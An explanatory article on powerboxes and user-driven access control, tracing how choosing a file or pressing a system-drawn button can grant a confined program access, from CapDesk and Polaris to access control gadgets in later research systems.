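# Powerboxes: granting software and AI agents access through the user's own selection

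## How choosing a file can also grant access to it

A powerbox is a trusted chooser, most often a file picker, that runs outside the program it serves. When the user picks an item in it, that one act both identifies the item to the program and grants access to it. The program starts with no access to the user's files, so what it can reach depends on what the user picks. The first powerboxes on the desktop, CapDesk and Polaris, date from the early 2000s. Versions of the arrangement have since appeared in phones, browsers and cloud services, and developers now apply it to AI agents, which need a user's files and accounts to be of much use.

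Suppose a user wants to open one letter in a text editor, on a disk that holds 40,000 files. On a conventional desktop, the editor runs with all the permissions of the user's account, so it can also read the other 39,999 files, delete them, encrypt them for ransom or send them to a stranger. *Paradigm Regained* (Miller and Shapiro, 2003) uses Solitaire as an example. The game needs a window, the player's clicks and perhaps a place to save, yet it could search the player's email for secrets and sell them without breaking any of the operating system's rules. As the blog essay *What Are Capabilities?* (Habitat Chronicles, 2017) explains, when a program saves a file, the operating system checks whether the user may write to it but cannot tell whether the user asked for that write.

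Choosing an editor from a reputable company gives only limited protection. Microsoft introduced a flaw into Windows Notepad in 2025 when it added support for Markdown, a simple notation for formatted text. If a user clicked a malicious link in a Markdown file, Notepad could load and run remote files with the user's own permissions, as Help Net Security reported in *Windows Notepad Markdown feature opens door to RCE (CVE-2026-20841)*. Skliarenko and Wang (2026), in *CVE-2026-20841*, attribute the flaw to improper validation of links. The University of Michigan's *ITS IA Advisory* warned that attackers had redirected update traffic for Notepad++, a different editor, and delivered backdoor software to targeted machines in place of the updates.

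If the editor gets only the letter, it starts with its own program files and a limited scratch space, and the user's choice adds one file. *Aligning Security and Usability* (Yee, 2004) recommended this starting point for applications in general. A hostile or hijacked editor can still ruin the letter, plant something in it for the next program that opens it, or leak it if there is a network connection. It can't reach the rest of the disk, provided it has no other permissions. The Notepad attack worked by making Notepad start other software, so an editor that could still launch programs under the user's account could use them to reach all 40,000 files again.

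### Names and access

Designation means indicating a particular item, for example by clicking on the letter's icon or typing its name. Authority is what a program can bring about, directly or through other programs. Miller and Shapiro distinguish it from permission, which covers only direct access. If Alice may read a password file and sends Bob copies of the text, Bob has the authority to read the file even though he lacks permission. Anyone estimating the damage a bad editor could do has to count authority, because the editor could steal a file through another program.

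Most of what the conventional editor can do relies on ambient authority, which a program has because of whose account it runs in, without anyone giving it the specific item. In *Capability Myths Demolished*, Miller, Yee and Shapiro compare this to a world of doors without keys, where each door opens automatically for any approved visitor. Because visitors never choose a key, they never indicate which of their rights they are using, or for what purpose.

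A capability is an unforgeable reference that both identifies an item and permits its use. The letter's path name is not a capability, because any program can write any path, including the path of the user's tax return. A file that the operating system has already opened and handed to a program is much closer to being one, because the program can't make up such a file or use it before receiving it.

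A confined program starts with access to only those of the user's items that it needs to run. Confinement serves the rule of least authority, under which a program should have only the authority its present job needs. How much authority a job needs depends on how the user's choice reaches the program. Miller and Shapiro show this with two Unix commands that make the same copy of a file. The first is `cp letter.txt copy.txt`. The shell, the program that interprets typed commands, passes `cp` the two file names as strings. To turn them into files, `cp` must look them up among the user's files. Because it has to work for whatever names the user might type, the least authority it can work with is the power to read and write every file the user can.

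The second command is `cat < letter.txt > copy.txt`. The shell looks up both names, opens the letter for reading and the copy for writing, and passes `cat` two file descriptors, which are numbers a running program uses to refer to its open files, so `cat` never needs the names. On an ordinary Unix system `cat` still runs with all the user's authority, as Miller and Shapiro acknowledge, but it would do this job just as well without any of that authority.

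An ordinary Open dialog works like `cp`, in that the program receives a file's name and then opens the file itself. When the user clicks on a letter, the dialog gives the editor the letter's path name, and the editor requests that file from the operating system. The editor could request a different file instead. Yee proposed that the dialog return a handle to the opened file, and that the editor lose its general access to the disk. The dialog would look and work the same for the user.

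Separating names from access causes another problem. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) illustrates it with a nearly true story from the timesharing company Tymshare. A compiler there had permission to write files in its own directory, where it kept usage statistics. The billing file was in the same directory. A customer gave the billing file's name as the place for debugging output, and the compiler used its own permission to write there, overwriting the bills. Hardy calls a program a confused deputy when it is tricked into using its own authority on an item named by someone with less authority.

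Tymshare's first repair was a system call that let the compiler declare whose authority it was using, but some applications soon needed more than two authorities. Capabilities make the declaration unnecessary. The compiler holds a reference to the statistics file and receives another from the customer for the output file. A customer without access to the billing file has no reference to it to pass along. If the letter contains an instruction to insert the contents of another file, a conventional editor may follow it and use the user's authority to open a file that the letter's sender could never have opened. A confined editor would have the file's name but no reference that would let it open the file.

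This protection has a proven limit. In *On access control, capabilities, their equivalence, and confused deputy attacks*, Rajani, Garg and Rezk (2016) formally defined the problem and found that capabilities stop many attacks in which the adversary explicitly designates the target, but not all attacks in which the designation is implicit. For instance, an editor holding two letters that the user opened might act on text in one and overwrite the other, using access it legitimately has. The researchers also found restrictions on programs under which capabilities prevent every such attack, but they acknowledged that these restrictions make the programming language useless for almost all practical purposes.

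### From request to grant

A powerbox gives an application access to the file a user clicks, much as the shell gives `cat` access to a file the user names. Seaborn (2005) described the mechanism in *Call-return interface for file choosers?*, a post to the developers of GTK, a toolkit for building graphical applications. He wanted to move GTK's file chooser out of the application and into a separate, trusted process. A month later, he reported in *Announce* (2005) that it was working with Leafpad, a simple text editor. For the letter, the steps are as follows.

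1. The confined editor requests an item of some kind, here a text file to open.
2. The chooser, a separate process with the user's full authority, shows the available files. It can list all 40,000, and the editor sees none of the list.
3. The user selects the letter.
4. The system creates a grant, meaning access to this letter for certain operations, such as reading and writing, and for a certain time.
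5. The editor receives the letter, ideally as a file already open.
6. The grant ends when the editor closes the letter or exits, or earlier if someone revokes it.

For the user's selection to work as a grant of access, the application's request has to stay vague. Seaborn ruled out letting an application set a default path for the chooser to open. If the chooser appeared with a private key already highlighted, one careless press of Enter would grant access to it. His own design comes fairly close to allowing this, since the request may include a starting folder and a default file name. Sandstorm, a platform for running web applications, is stricter. An application there can request "a calendar" but not a specific one, and the user chooses which calendar to supply.

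The permissions in a grant matter as much as the choice of file. Read access is enough to display the letter. Write access lets the editor save changes without showing a second dialog, but it also lets the editor erase the letter. How long the grant lasts is a similar choice, because an editor that reopens yesterday's letter at startup needs a grant that stays valid after the program closes.

Revocation takes some engineering because the system cannot simply take a capability back from a program that holds it. Miller, Yee and Shapiro describe the standard solution, which goes back to David Redell's work in 1974. The system gives the editor a reference to a forwarder, which relays each request to the letter. To revoke access, the system makes the forwarder drop its link to the letter. The editor keeps its reference but can no longer use it to reach the letter, and neither can any program with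 which the editor shared it. Revocation can't recover text that the editor has already copied.

If the user presses Cancel, the editor receives a reply with no file in it. The reply implies that someone saw the chooser and declined, but it doesn't reveal any file names, which folders the user looked through, or whether the disk holds a suitable file. The editor's access doesn't change. Nothing in this process stops the editor from asking again, so a badly behaved program can still pester the user with requests.

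### Telling a powerbox from its look-alikes

A window that lists files is a powerbox only if the program had no access to the item before the user selected it and the selection alone granted that access. Most such windows don't meet both conditions.

| What the user sees | Did the program lack access before the selection? | Did the selection alone supply it? |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary file dialog | No. The program could already open any file the user can. | No. The dialog returns a name. |
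| Permission prompt | Yes, in the usual case. | No. The program chose what to ask for, and pressing "Allow" supplies the access. |
| Install-time permission list | No. Installation already granted a whole class of items. | No. |
| Powerbox | Yes. | Yes. |

The permission prompt is the mechanism most similar to a file chooser. Yee calls prompts security by admonition and choosers security by designation. The program initiates a prompt, and the user may have no idea why, whereas a user choosing a file is already looking for the letter and knows why the editor should have it. Sandstorm's powerbox shows the question "Which calendar should the app use?", and the user's answer also grants access, so no separate yes-or-no question is needed. Seaborn argued that confirmation boxes "just train the user to press 'OK' all the time". Habitat Chronicles makes the same complaint and adds that users cannot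 judge many of a program's internal operations anyway. Both are reporting experience, and neither gives figures.

An install-time list fails for a different reason. When the user installs the editor, nobody knows which letters it will have to open later, so the list must cover every document it might ever need. *The Structure of Authority* (Miller, Tulloh and Shapiro, 2005) raises this objection to sandboxes with a fixed policy file, because the least authority a program needs changes as it runs, and how much is adequate becomes clear only when the program makes a request. A powerbox grants access only after that request.

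The test applies to a program and a chooser together. The same picker is a powerbox for a confined editor but an ordinary dialog for an editor that can already open any file on the disk. A picker that shows "Allow this program to open the file?" after the user selects a file fails the second question, because the selection alone did not grant access. The test does not limit how much access a selection can grant. If a user selects a folder of 3,000 letters through a powerbox, the program gains access to all of them.

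Granting access through file selection does not suit every program. Yee concedes that search tools and disk utilities need the entire disk, and that users could not reasonably select each file. He suggests that users grant this access by installing such programs in a special folder. This is still a deliberate act by the user, but it grants far more access than choosing a single file.

### What the arrangement takes for granted

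The chooser protects files only if the editor is confined, with no other route to the disk through a helper program or a hole in the sandbox. The editor must also be unable to send the chooser fake clicks, because it could then select files for itself. Seaborn therefore required a trusted path, a channel that lets the user be sure the chooser is real and ensures that the chooser's input comes from the user.

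The chooser must also be free of malicious code and serious bugs, because it needs authority over all 40,000 files to offer them. Miller, Tulloh and Shapiro acknowledge that a flaw in CapDesk leaves its users as exposed as a flaw in any application leaves people who don't use CapDesk. The benefit is that users have to rely this completely on one chooser, which its developers can keep small and examine closely, rather than on every editor, game and spreadsheet on the machine.

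Finally, the user has to know which program is requesting access. Seaborn considered a malicious spreadsheet that takes over Gnumeric, a spreadsheet program, and opens a powerbox to try to get access to `.ssh`, the folder where Unix users commonly keep their login keys. He thought the attempt would probably fail, because a user has no reason to pick that folder when Gnumeric unexpectedly opens a file chooser. But a user who mistakes the window for part of a login tool, and was already about to select a key, will give Gnumeric access to it.

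## The first powerboxes on the desktop, 2002 to 2009

The programmer Marc Stiegler was the main developer of three systems that brought the powerbox to ordinary desktops. CapDesk was a graphical desktop that could confine only programs written in a special language, and DarpaBrowser was a web browser that ran inside it. Polaris applied the same method to existing Windows XP programs, such as Excel and Word, but some of its protection was weaker than CapDesk's.

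### CapDesk and its caplets

CapDesk looked like a conventional desktop and ran as an ordinary program in the user's account. It launched applications called caplets, which developers had to write in E, the language CapDesk itself was written in. Caplets were confined because E programs consist of objects, small units of code and data, that can affect anything outside themselves only by sending messages through references they already hold. These references serve as the objects' capabilities.

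In *The Structure of Authority*, Miller and colleagues list four ways an object can get a reference to another object. It may have created the other object, or have held the reference since the system began. Its creator may have built the reference in from the start (endowment), or an object that already holds the reference may send it in a message (introduction). CapDesk used equivalents of endowment and introduction for whole applications. A caplet received some resources permanently at installation, and received one of the user's files only when the user chose it.

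The permanent resources, called the caplet's installation endowment, are the ones a program needs every time it runs, whichever file it is editing. For most programs, these include the executable file, shared libraries, fonts and a place for temporary files. A text editor with only these resources can learn very little about its user.

A mail program needs much more access. Miller (2006), in *Robust Composition*, describes a hypothetical caplet called CapMail, which needs access to a mail server. The user would grant this once, when configuring the program, rather than for each message. CapMail also needs the address book, and a virus with access to both could mail itself to the user's friends. Miller considers mail programs the worst case among the applications that ordinary people use regularly. Even with a file chooser, anyone who installs one relies on its developers not to abuse this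 combined access.

Once a caplet was installed, the user could give it a file by double-clicking the file, selecting it in the Open dialog or dragging it onto the program. CapDesk then sent the caplet a request that included a reference to the file, without separately asking the user about access. In the earlier example, the shell supplies `cat` with its files in the same way, but the user types commands instead of using a mouse.

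CapDesk limited only the programs it launched. Software that the user installed in the usual way kept all the authority of the account, and if such a program corrupted the account, CapDesk's protection was worthless. CapDesk also could not keep different users' accounts apart, so it relied on the underlying operating system to do that.

E let developers divide authority further inside a caplet. In Excel, every component can use everything that Excel can use, so a malicious square-root function could overwrite the open spreadsheet. A well-written caplet has a small startup module that receives all the caplet's authority and passes each component only its share. The mathematics library would not get access to the address book or the network. Miller argues that such reductions multiply, because each level removes part of the exposure left by the level above. His argument is geometric, and he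 acknowledges that nobody yet knew how to measure it.

### The DarpaBrowser and its security review

The US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) funded the DarpaBrowser, a web browser, to test the approach. A browser's renderer, which turns a page's code into what the user sees, regularly processes content from unknown sources. The DarpaBrowser could accept a renderer as a plug-in and treat it as potentially malicious. It could also launch caplets that the user downloaded from the web, with only the access that the user's actions gave them. Miller describes it as a proof of concept and not yet a practical browser.

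DARPA also sponsored a security review by David Wagner, a computer security researcher, and E. Dean Tribble. They examined release 0.8.12 of E, which included CapDesk and the browser. According to Miller, they found many vulnerabilities and explained their implications. According to ERights, the E project's website, they still called the browser problem "at or beyond the state of the art in security" and the experiment "a real success". They thought E made it easier to build boundaries between software components that don't trust each other, but they left many questions open.

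The reviewers praised the architecture but found vulnerabilities in the software that Stiegler and his colleagues had built. Vulnerabilities could arise, for example, in older libraries that did not follow E's rules. The developers restricted these libraries by hand, a process they called taming, and Miller says only that it gave "some confidence, under some circumstances". The review was also not fully independent, because Tribble had written parts of E, so its long list of faults is more persuasive than its endorsement.

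### Yee's case against warnings

CapDesk and the DarpaBrowser followed eight of the ten principles for secure interfaces that Ka-Ping Yee published in 2002. In his 2004 article, Yee argued for building software this way in general, because security and convenience conflict when a computer lacks information about which results its user wants. The user's clicks and selections already contain much of that information, but conventional software discards it and then prompts the user for it again.

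He described the problem as a mismatch between what a program can attempt and what the user would find acceptable at that moment. On Windows and Unix, a program can attempt nearly anything the user can, so the mismatch is enormous. A system that tries to cover the gap with warnings has to guess when to interrupt, so it will interrupt people who have already made their wishes clear and miss some actions they would have refused. A program that starts with almost no access can attempt little, and each thing the user asks of it extends its access by about the right amount.

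Email attachments are an everyday example of this. Attaching a photograph both identifies it and lets the recipient see it, and nobody expects a second dialog asking whether the recipient may read the file. Yee contrasts this with Microsoft Outlook, which displayed a virus warning whenever a user opened an attachment. The user could then open the file or save it to disk, and would presumably open a saved file from there. Because the warning appeared for every attachment, users learned to ignore warnings, including the rare one that mattered.

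Yee advised designers tempted to add a prompt asking whether an action is acceptable to look instead at how the user specified the action in the first place. They could then move that part of the interface out of the application and into software the user trusts, which would pass the application the instruction and the access together. Yee applied this to file dialogs and proposed a version for email. If a user picked a recipient from a system-wide address book, the program would receive a "mail handle" that let it send mail to that one address. Without general network access, a worm could not mail itself to everyone else in the book.

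His treatment of email worms also shows a weakness in the approach. MyDoom, Netsky and Sobig spread largely because people double-clicked on attachments. Double-clicking opens a document but launches an application, so users who meant only to read something ran the worm instead. They had selected the attachment deliberately, but the computer did something with it that they didn't intend. A system that infers permission from clicks can make the same mistake.

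Yee proposed separating the two meanings. Double-clicking would launch programs in the Applications folder and only display files everywhere else. Mac users already installed most of their programs by dragging them into that folder, so they would lose almost nothing. He acknowledged that this would not stop a malicious program that someone installed, so he also recommended the finer limits on file and email access.

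Yee didn't think designers could eliminate warnings. The action that should grant permission may happen somewhere the trusted software can't observe, or the system's controls may be too coarse to express what the user wants. People also make mistakes. In these cases he advised designers to show the consequences of an action neutrally and, if possible, without interrupting the user's work.

### How Polaris confined ordinary Windows programs

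Few people were going to give up Excel for a spreadsheet written in E, so Stiegler worked with Yee, Miller, Alan Karp and Tyler Close at Hewlett-Packard Laboratories on a version for existing software. *Polaris* (Stiegler, Karp and colleagues, 2006) describes the system, which ran on Windows XP. It changed only how applications started, without altering the applications or Windows.

The user first configured an application to run under Polaris. The developers called this "polarizing" the application and called the result a pet. Each pet ran in its own Windows account, which had few permissions and could not read the user's files. Like a caplet, a pet had an installation endowment. The user also named the pet and could link it to file types, so that double-clicking a spreadsheet would open it in the polarized Excel.

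A user could create several pets from one application. One browser pet could store passwords for the company's internal network, while another, running under a different account, visited outside websites. A hostile site in the outside browser would have no access to the internal passwords.

Polaris then had to get the user's chosen file into the restricted account. If the user double-clicked a file, Polaris treated that as choosing it. If Excel was already running and the user clicked File Open, Polaris detected Excel's dialog box and replaced it with one from its own powerbox. The user selected a spreadsheet as usual, and Polaris made it available to Excel.

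When the user double-clicked an Excel file, Polaris copied it into a folder that the restricted account could use, started a synchronizer to keep the copy and the original consistent, and then launched Excel in the restricted account. Excel worked on the copy, and the synchronizer copied the changes back to the original.

Windows keeps an access control list for every file, recording which accounts may use it. Polaris could have added the restricted account to the spreadsheet's list and let Excel edit the original. Stiegler and colleagues had two reasons for not doing this. First, many applications, including Word, create temporary files in the same folder as the document, so Polaris would have had to let the restricted account write to the whole folder. That would have greatly increased the damage a virus could do. Second, the user might not have the right to change the list, particularly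 for files on a shared network drive.

Another advantage of the copy was that the restricted account never had permission to change the original spreadsheet. It had only the authority to change it indirectly while the synchronizer was running. If the machine crashed, the synchronizer stopped and that authority ended. An edited access control list would have survived the crash, leaving a permission that someone had to find and remove.

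A virus could still damage the file the user chose, as with any powerbox, because the synchronizer would carry changes from the copy back to the original. But the virus could not add itself to the startup folder, and it could alter only the restricted account's part of the Windows Registry, the database of settings. The user could undo those changes by polarizing the application again.

User Account Protection in Microsoft's Windows Vista, the successor to XP, let people work without administrator privileges, which helped to protect the system's files. Stiegler and colleagues objected that it did little to protect the user's own data, which identity thieves and ransomware target.

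### The pilot at Hewlett-Packard

From June 2005, 15 people at HP Labs, 10 at other Hewlett-Packard sites and some outside the company used the first test version of Polaris. They mostly didn't notice it. The developers installed it on one executive's machine without telling the executive, who worked for several days without trouble before they explained. Several users ran viruses in polarized applications without harm. People who always used a polarized browser found little or no spyware on their machines.

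These reports show that people could do office work with Polaris running. They can't show how much it reduced infections, because the pilot had no comparison group using unprotected machines, and the evidence came from users' reports and the developers' observations. There were few participants, and more than half of those within the company worked in the same laboratories as the developers. These employees may have been more patient with an experimental tool and better at spotting problems than other office workers.

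Participants could also bypass the confinement. Polaris added an OpenSafe command to the menu for a file, but the ordinary Open command remained, and it ran the application with all the user's permissions. This made the pilot practical, because people could keep working when a polarized program failed, but it also exposed the account to any virus in a file they opened with the ordinary command. The developers gave no figures for how often people used that command, which would have been one of the more useful measures of whether the confined programs were good enough.

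A second test version followed in June 2006. HP Labs added four users and planned to add 10 to 20 more, and the developers arranged outside trials at George Mason University and with the US Navy in Monterey, California. Hewlett-Packard then had no plans to sell Polaris. The security writer Adam Shostack had seen it at the company's stand at the RSA security conference and thought it had commercial promise. His *Cool Tech At RSA* also points readers to a December 2004 mailing-list discussion of weaknesses in how Polaris isolated programs.

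### What Polaris could not handle

Polaris had trouble with linked spreadsheets. When a user opened a file whose formulas depended on other files, the polarized Excel could not access those others because the user had chosen only the first. Polaris could not safely supply every file a spreadsheet mentioned, because a hostile spreadsheet could then gain access to the user's tax return by mentioning it. Stiegler and colleagues wrote that they needed to find a user action that would indicate the additional files. They had a solution, but it was not ready for the 2006 version.

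Other programs failed for technical reasons. Direct3D, the Windows software for 3D graphics, did not work with Polaris's security mechanism, so many games would not run. The encryption program PGP would not run either. Some operations in Cygwin, a Unix-style command shell for Windows, changed access control lists in ways that interfered with Polaris. Users had to run these programs unconfined or do without them.

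Windows itself had a more serious weakness. Any program could send messages to any window on the desktop, including messages that stood for clicks and commands, and the program that owned the window would act on them with its own privileges. A virus in a polarized Excel could thus get around the limits of its restricted account by sending commands to an unconfined program. This is another instance of the confused deputy problem, with forged window messages in place of a file name. The weakness also threatened the powerbox, because its window was on the same desktop and its process could open every file.

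The 2006 version blocked these messages with a Windows feature. Turning it on exposed bugs elsewhere in the system. Users of polarized programs could copy and paste pictures but not text until the developers wrote a workaround. Shostack had suggested that other Windows mechanisms, jobs and window stations, might prevent the attacks discussed on the mailing list.

The same version of Polaris did not restrict network access. A virus in a polarized Word could read the open document and send it to a competitor. The user had given Word the document for editing, but Polaris could not allow editing without also allowing the document to leave the machine. Stiegler and colleagues hoped to solve the problem with a custom firewall. Yee's mail handles would have solved part of it by requiring the user to choose where a message could go as well as which file to open.

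### Knowing which program is asking

A malicious spreadsheet like the one Seaborn imagined is more likely to succeed when its dialog appears on top of another program. Suppose a user is writing in Word when a virus in an Excel macro, a small program inside a spreadsheet, opens a file dialog over the Word window. The user assumes that Word opened the dialog and selects a confidential report, which the powerbox gives to Excel.

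Polaris tried to prevent this mistake by showing the user's name for the pet in the title bars of its main windows and dialogs, between double angle brackets, as in `<<InternetExplorer>>`. Programs running outside Polaris had no such label. The user chose the name while configuring the pet, so it was familiar and did not depend on what the application called itself. But the label helped only if the user looked at it, and people don't usually read the title bar of a dialog they think they asked for.

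Labels on an ordinary desktop also depend on a window system whose designers assumed that programs would trust one another. In 2004, Jonathan Shapiro and colleagues described an alternative, the EROS Window System, written for the capability-based operating system EROS. It treated every application as potentially hostile, kept applications from spying on each other's windows, and tied transfers such as cut and paste to something the user had done. It had fewer than 4,500 lines of code, about a tenth the size of earlier trusted window systems, so security evaluators could realistically examine all of it. Polaris, by contrast, had to add its protections to Windows from the outside, and each repair risked breaking something that applications relied on. Later work extended protections like those of the EROS Window System to buttons and other controls inside an application's own window.

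### Plash, ebox and SCoopFS

Mark Seaborn, whose GTK file chooser is described in the previous section, applied the same principle to typed commands. According to ERights, his Plash (Principle of Least Authority Shell) resembled an ordinary Unix shell, but naming a file in a command also gave the command access to it. Even `cp` could work without access to the rest of the disk, and the user could type the same line as before.

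Zero Install, a system for running software straight from its publisher's website, had a companion called ebox that combined downloading a program with confining it. Users could try an unfamiliar program from the web without giving it access to everything in their account.

SCoopFS (Simple Cooperative File Sharing), which Karp, Stiegler and Close described in 2009, extended the idea from programs to people. A user chose a file and the person who should have it, and the software handled authentication, authorization and encryption without asking about them. The user's choice, which in Polaris determined which file a program could open, now also determined who else could receive the file. A recipient who had read the file could still pass on its contents.

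## From files to cameras, clipboards and location: user-driven access control, 2012 to 2016

By 2011, Android, iOS and web browsers ran each program in isolation, so they already had the kind of confinement that Polaris had to impose on Windows XP. But their programs needed access to more than files. A map needs the user's location and a video call needs the camera, and a file dialog can't supply either. *User-Driven Access Control* (Roesner, Kohno and colleagues, 2012) extended the approach of CapDesk and Polaris to everything on a device that belongs to the user, including the camera and other sensors, the clipboard, the contact list, the ability to send text messages, and the photos and documents that other programs hold.

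At the time, Android showed a list of permissions at installation and then let the program use them at any time. iOS displayed a prompt the first time a program wanted to use a resource. Every program could access the clipboard, and web pages mostly had no access to devices. Roesner and colleagues traced the problems with these approaches to a common cause. When a user taps a camera icon inside a program, the operating system registers only a tap at certain coordinates in a window whose contents the program drew. It cannot determine from the tap that the user wants a photo, so it must request permission separately.

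Their remedy was to make that one icon an access control gadget, a button or other control that the system draws and operates inside a program's own window. Clicking it does what the user wanted and gives the program the access it needs.

### One click on a camera button

Each type of resource has a resource monitor, a privileged program that alone can operate that resource. The operating system's maker must approve and sign each monitor, much as it would a device driver. Monitors supply the gadgets that other programs embed.

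Suppose a note-taking program needs a photo of a receipt. When it lays out its window, it asks the kernel, the core of the operating system, for a camera gadget of the type "take-picture" at a certain position. The kernel starts the camera monitor if necessary and assigns it that patch of the window, where the monitor draws the gadget as a button. When the user clicks the button, the kernel notifies the monitor and gives it an anonymous identifier for the program whose window contains the button. The monitor takes the photo and sends it through the kernel to the note-taking program.

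The program can never operate the camera itself. It receives the photo as soon as the user clicks, so its access is limited to the moment the user chose. If the click instead gave it permission to take one picture, it could save that permission and use it later, when the phone was pointed at something the user didn't mean to photograph.

The camera gadget is a powerbox because the program had no photo before the click, and the click alone supplied one. A file picker lets the user answer a program's vague request by selecting one item from many, whereas a camera gadget lets the user decide only whether and when to press the button. The program has already decided which resource to request and where to put the button, so it matters a lot that the user understands what the button does.

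Some users dislike buttons, so the design also gives certain key combinations, mouse gestures and voice commands the same effect. The kernel checks raw input for them. When it detects Ctrl-V, the clipboard monitor passes the copied content to the program in use, which cannot read the clipboard at other times. Programs can keep their own shortcuts. In the text editor Vi, typing "yy" would still copy a line within the editor, but not to the system clipboard.

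Text boxes can also be gadgets. Browsers store names, addresses and card numbers to fill in forms, and a badly written browser may leak them to a website before the user submits anything. Roesner and colleagues built text boxes controlled by an autocomplete monitor, so the program receives the text only after the user leaves the box.

### Making sure the button and the click are real

Polaris had to run on a desktop where any program could send forged clicks to any window. Roesner and colleagues instead assumed a kernel with full control of the screen and input devices, and had the kernel use that control to enforce a trusted path between the user and each gadget.

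The kernel isolates the gadget's pixels, so the surrounding program cannot repaint a button that shares the user's location to look like one that closes a window. A program might still cover part of the gadget, for instance by putting false labels over the copy and paste buttons to swap their meanings. Gadgets must therefore be opaque and completely visible. If anything covers even a corner, the kernel greys out the gadget and ignores clicks on it.

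An attacker could also exploit timing, for example with a game that gets the user to click rapidly in one spot and then puts a camera button under the pointer just before the next click. The kernel therefore activates a gadget only after it has been fully visible in the same place for at least 200 milliseconds, and deactivates it temporarily if it moves. A fade-in shows the user that the button is becoming active. The researchers did not test whether people mind the delay. They expected that people would not, as the developers of Chrome and Firefox had assumed about similar delays.

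Finally, only input from physical devices such as the keyboard, mouse, touchscreen and microphone can grant access. Otherwise, a program could click its own camera button. This condition also blocks legitimate software that clicks on a user's behalf, such as interface-testing tools and AI agents that operate a screen. The kernel also draws the pointer over a gadget, because a program that could draw a false pointer could mislead users about where they were clicking.

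The system needs no special defense against fake gadgets. A program can draw a perfect copy of the camera button, but a click on the copy goes to the program and doesn't grant it access to the camera.

The earlier EROS Window System let programs draw their own copy and paste buttons. The system controlled only the pointer, which showed a button's true function when it passed over the button. Roesner and colleagues tested this design with 139 people by giving some buttons labels that contradicted the pointer. The attack succeeded in 87% of trials because people followed the button's label. Sixty-one percent of participants reported not noticing the pointer's text at all, and mentioning it in the instructions made no significant difference. The researchers concluded that the system has to control the whole button.

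That conclusion creates a problem for developers, who want buttons that suit their own designs. One developer may want a location button to read "find deals" and another may want "check in here". The researchers proposed allowing a fixed set of colors and sizes, with human review for anything more unusual. Of the 55 relevant controls they examined in popular Android programs, 40 differed from a standard form only in color or size. They did not ask developers whether the standard form would be acceptable.

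### Programs inside other programs

News sites often contain advertisements from other companies. If one embedded a location gadget and copied the site's typeface and colors, a reader might click the gadget believing that the newspaper would receive the location. The Excel virus that opens a file dialog over Word exploits the same uncertainty about where a request comes from.

By default, only the outermost program can embed a working gadget. An embedded program needs permission for that particular resource from the program that contains it, which must in turn have permission from its own container, and so on up to the outermost program. The kernel checks each permission in this chain and displays an inactive gadget if any is missing.

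Access doesn't pass from a nested program to the one containing it. If the reader gives an advertisement her location, the newspaper showing the advertisement does not also gain access to it. The default depends on people being more aware of the outermost program than of anything nested in it. The researchers considered this likely but did not test it. The default also leaves the newspaper to decide which advertisers may ask its readers for access.

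### How long a click lasts

Roesner and colleagues defined four durations for a grant:

- **One-time** access supplies a single item, such as one photo.
- **Session** access lasts from one user action to another, such as from starting a video recording to stopping it. It also ends if the program exits.
- **Scheduled** access occurs at times or under conditions that the user set in advance, such as a text message every month as a reminder to pay the rent.
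- **Permanent** access lasts until the user revokes it.

One-time and session access fit least authority well because the user's actions mark when the program needs the resource. Scheduled and permanent access happen while the user is doing something else or is asleep, so no click shows that the user wanted a particular use. A program with permanent use of the camera could take a thousand pictures, and the system could not tell which ones the user would have approved.

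For scheduled access, the researchers proposed a gadget in which the user would set a time or place, such as every 12 hours for a backup, and the system would enforce it. This wouldn't cover unusual triggers. A program that sends a message when someone beats the high score in a game would need permanent access, because the system can't recognize a high score. To discourage developers from requesting permanent access needlessly, a monitor could require an extra confirmation and an app store could review the program more strictly. The design thus brings back the prompt for permanent access, the most dangerous kind of grant, although the researchers expected few programs to need it.

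Users also need a way to withdraw access when the gadget is no longer on the screen. The proposed solution was a control panel that users open from the system's own menus or with a reserved key combination such as Ctrl-Alt-Del, which programs cannot intercept.

A video call needs both the camera and the microphone, and pressing two buttons would be tedious. The system therefore offers a few combined gadgets that each grant access to several resources with one click. Programs cannot create their own combinations, because a program that needed only the camera could then display one button that granted access to everything on the phone.

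### A picker that cannot read what the user picks

Roesner and colleagues designed a content picker that offers items from many programs without having access to any of them, unlike the all-powerful file choosers in CapDesk and Polaris.

It works by nesting gadgets. A program that wants a photo embeds a "Choose content" button. When the user clicks it, the picker opens a window divided among content providers, which are programs that store the user's material. Each provider displays its items in its own isolated region. If the user selects a photo in Dropbox's region, the kernel gets the photo from Dropbox and delivers it to the program that embedded the button. The photo never passes through the picker, which only arranges the regions.

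An attacker who took over this picker would gain much less than one who took over the chooser in CapDesk. The picker also exposes less code to attack, because it doesn't have to interpret every provider's list of items. Providers can display their items in whatever way suits them, so a list of friends doesn't have to look like a folder of files. The researchers built a working provider for Dropbox and used the same method in reverse for saving.

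Searching weakens this separation because the picker sends the user's query to every provider. A search for "biopsy results" would reach the photo service and the social network as well as the program that holds the letter. Providers also score the relevance of their own results, and the researchers acknowledged that some might do this badly.

The kernel also does not verify that a provider sends the item it displayed. A dishonest provider could show a holiday photo and send a file designed to attack the program receiving it. Roesner and colleagues excluded this threat from their design, treating defense against malicious content as a separate research problem.

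### Browser flaws, surveys and a hundred Android programs

The researchers added about 2,500 lines of code to build their design into ServiceOS, an experimental Microsoft system that already isolated programs from one another. Adapting Microsoft Word took an add-in of about 145 lines. Drag-and-drop was nearly as fast as on Windows, with an event taking 0.47 milliseconds to reach a program, compared with 0.45.

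To estimate how many real flaws the design would prevent, the researchers collected 631 publicly known vulnerabilities in Chrome and Firefox. Most involved memory errors and other faults that gadgets do not address. Among the rest, the largest group, 44 flaws in Chrome and 26 in Firefox, involved access to things that belong to the user. The researchers judged that their design would eliminate 36 of those Chrome flaws and 25 of the Firefox ones.

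| Kind of flaw | Eliminated in Chrome | Eliminated in Firefox |
|---|---|---|
| Leaks of the user's data | 19 of 21 | 18 of 18 |
| Overloading the user's device, for example by filling the disk | 10 of 10 | 1 of 1 |
| Tricking the user into clicking on something hidden or mistimed | 4 of 4 | 1 of 1 |
| Faking the user's actions | 3 of 3 | 4 of 4 |
| Attacking one program through content from another | 0 of 6 | 1 of 2 |

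These figures come from reasoning about each flaw, not from running attacks against the finished system. They also can't account for mistakes in the new monitors. The two data leaks that remained in Chrome were autocomplete errors, such as filling in card details on an unencrypted page, and the developers of an autocomplete monitor could make the same mistakes.

Two online surveys measured what people expected from their devices. The first had the same 139 participants as the pointer experiment. The most common belief, held by over 40% of them, was that a program could read the clipboard only when the user pasted. The systems of the time did not enforce this limit, but gadgets would have.

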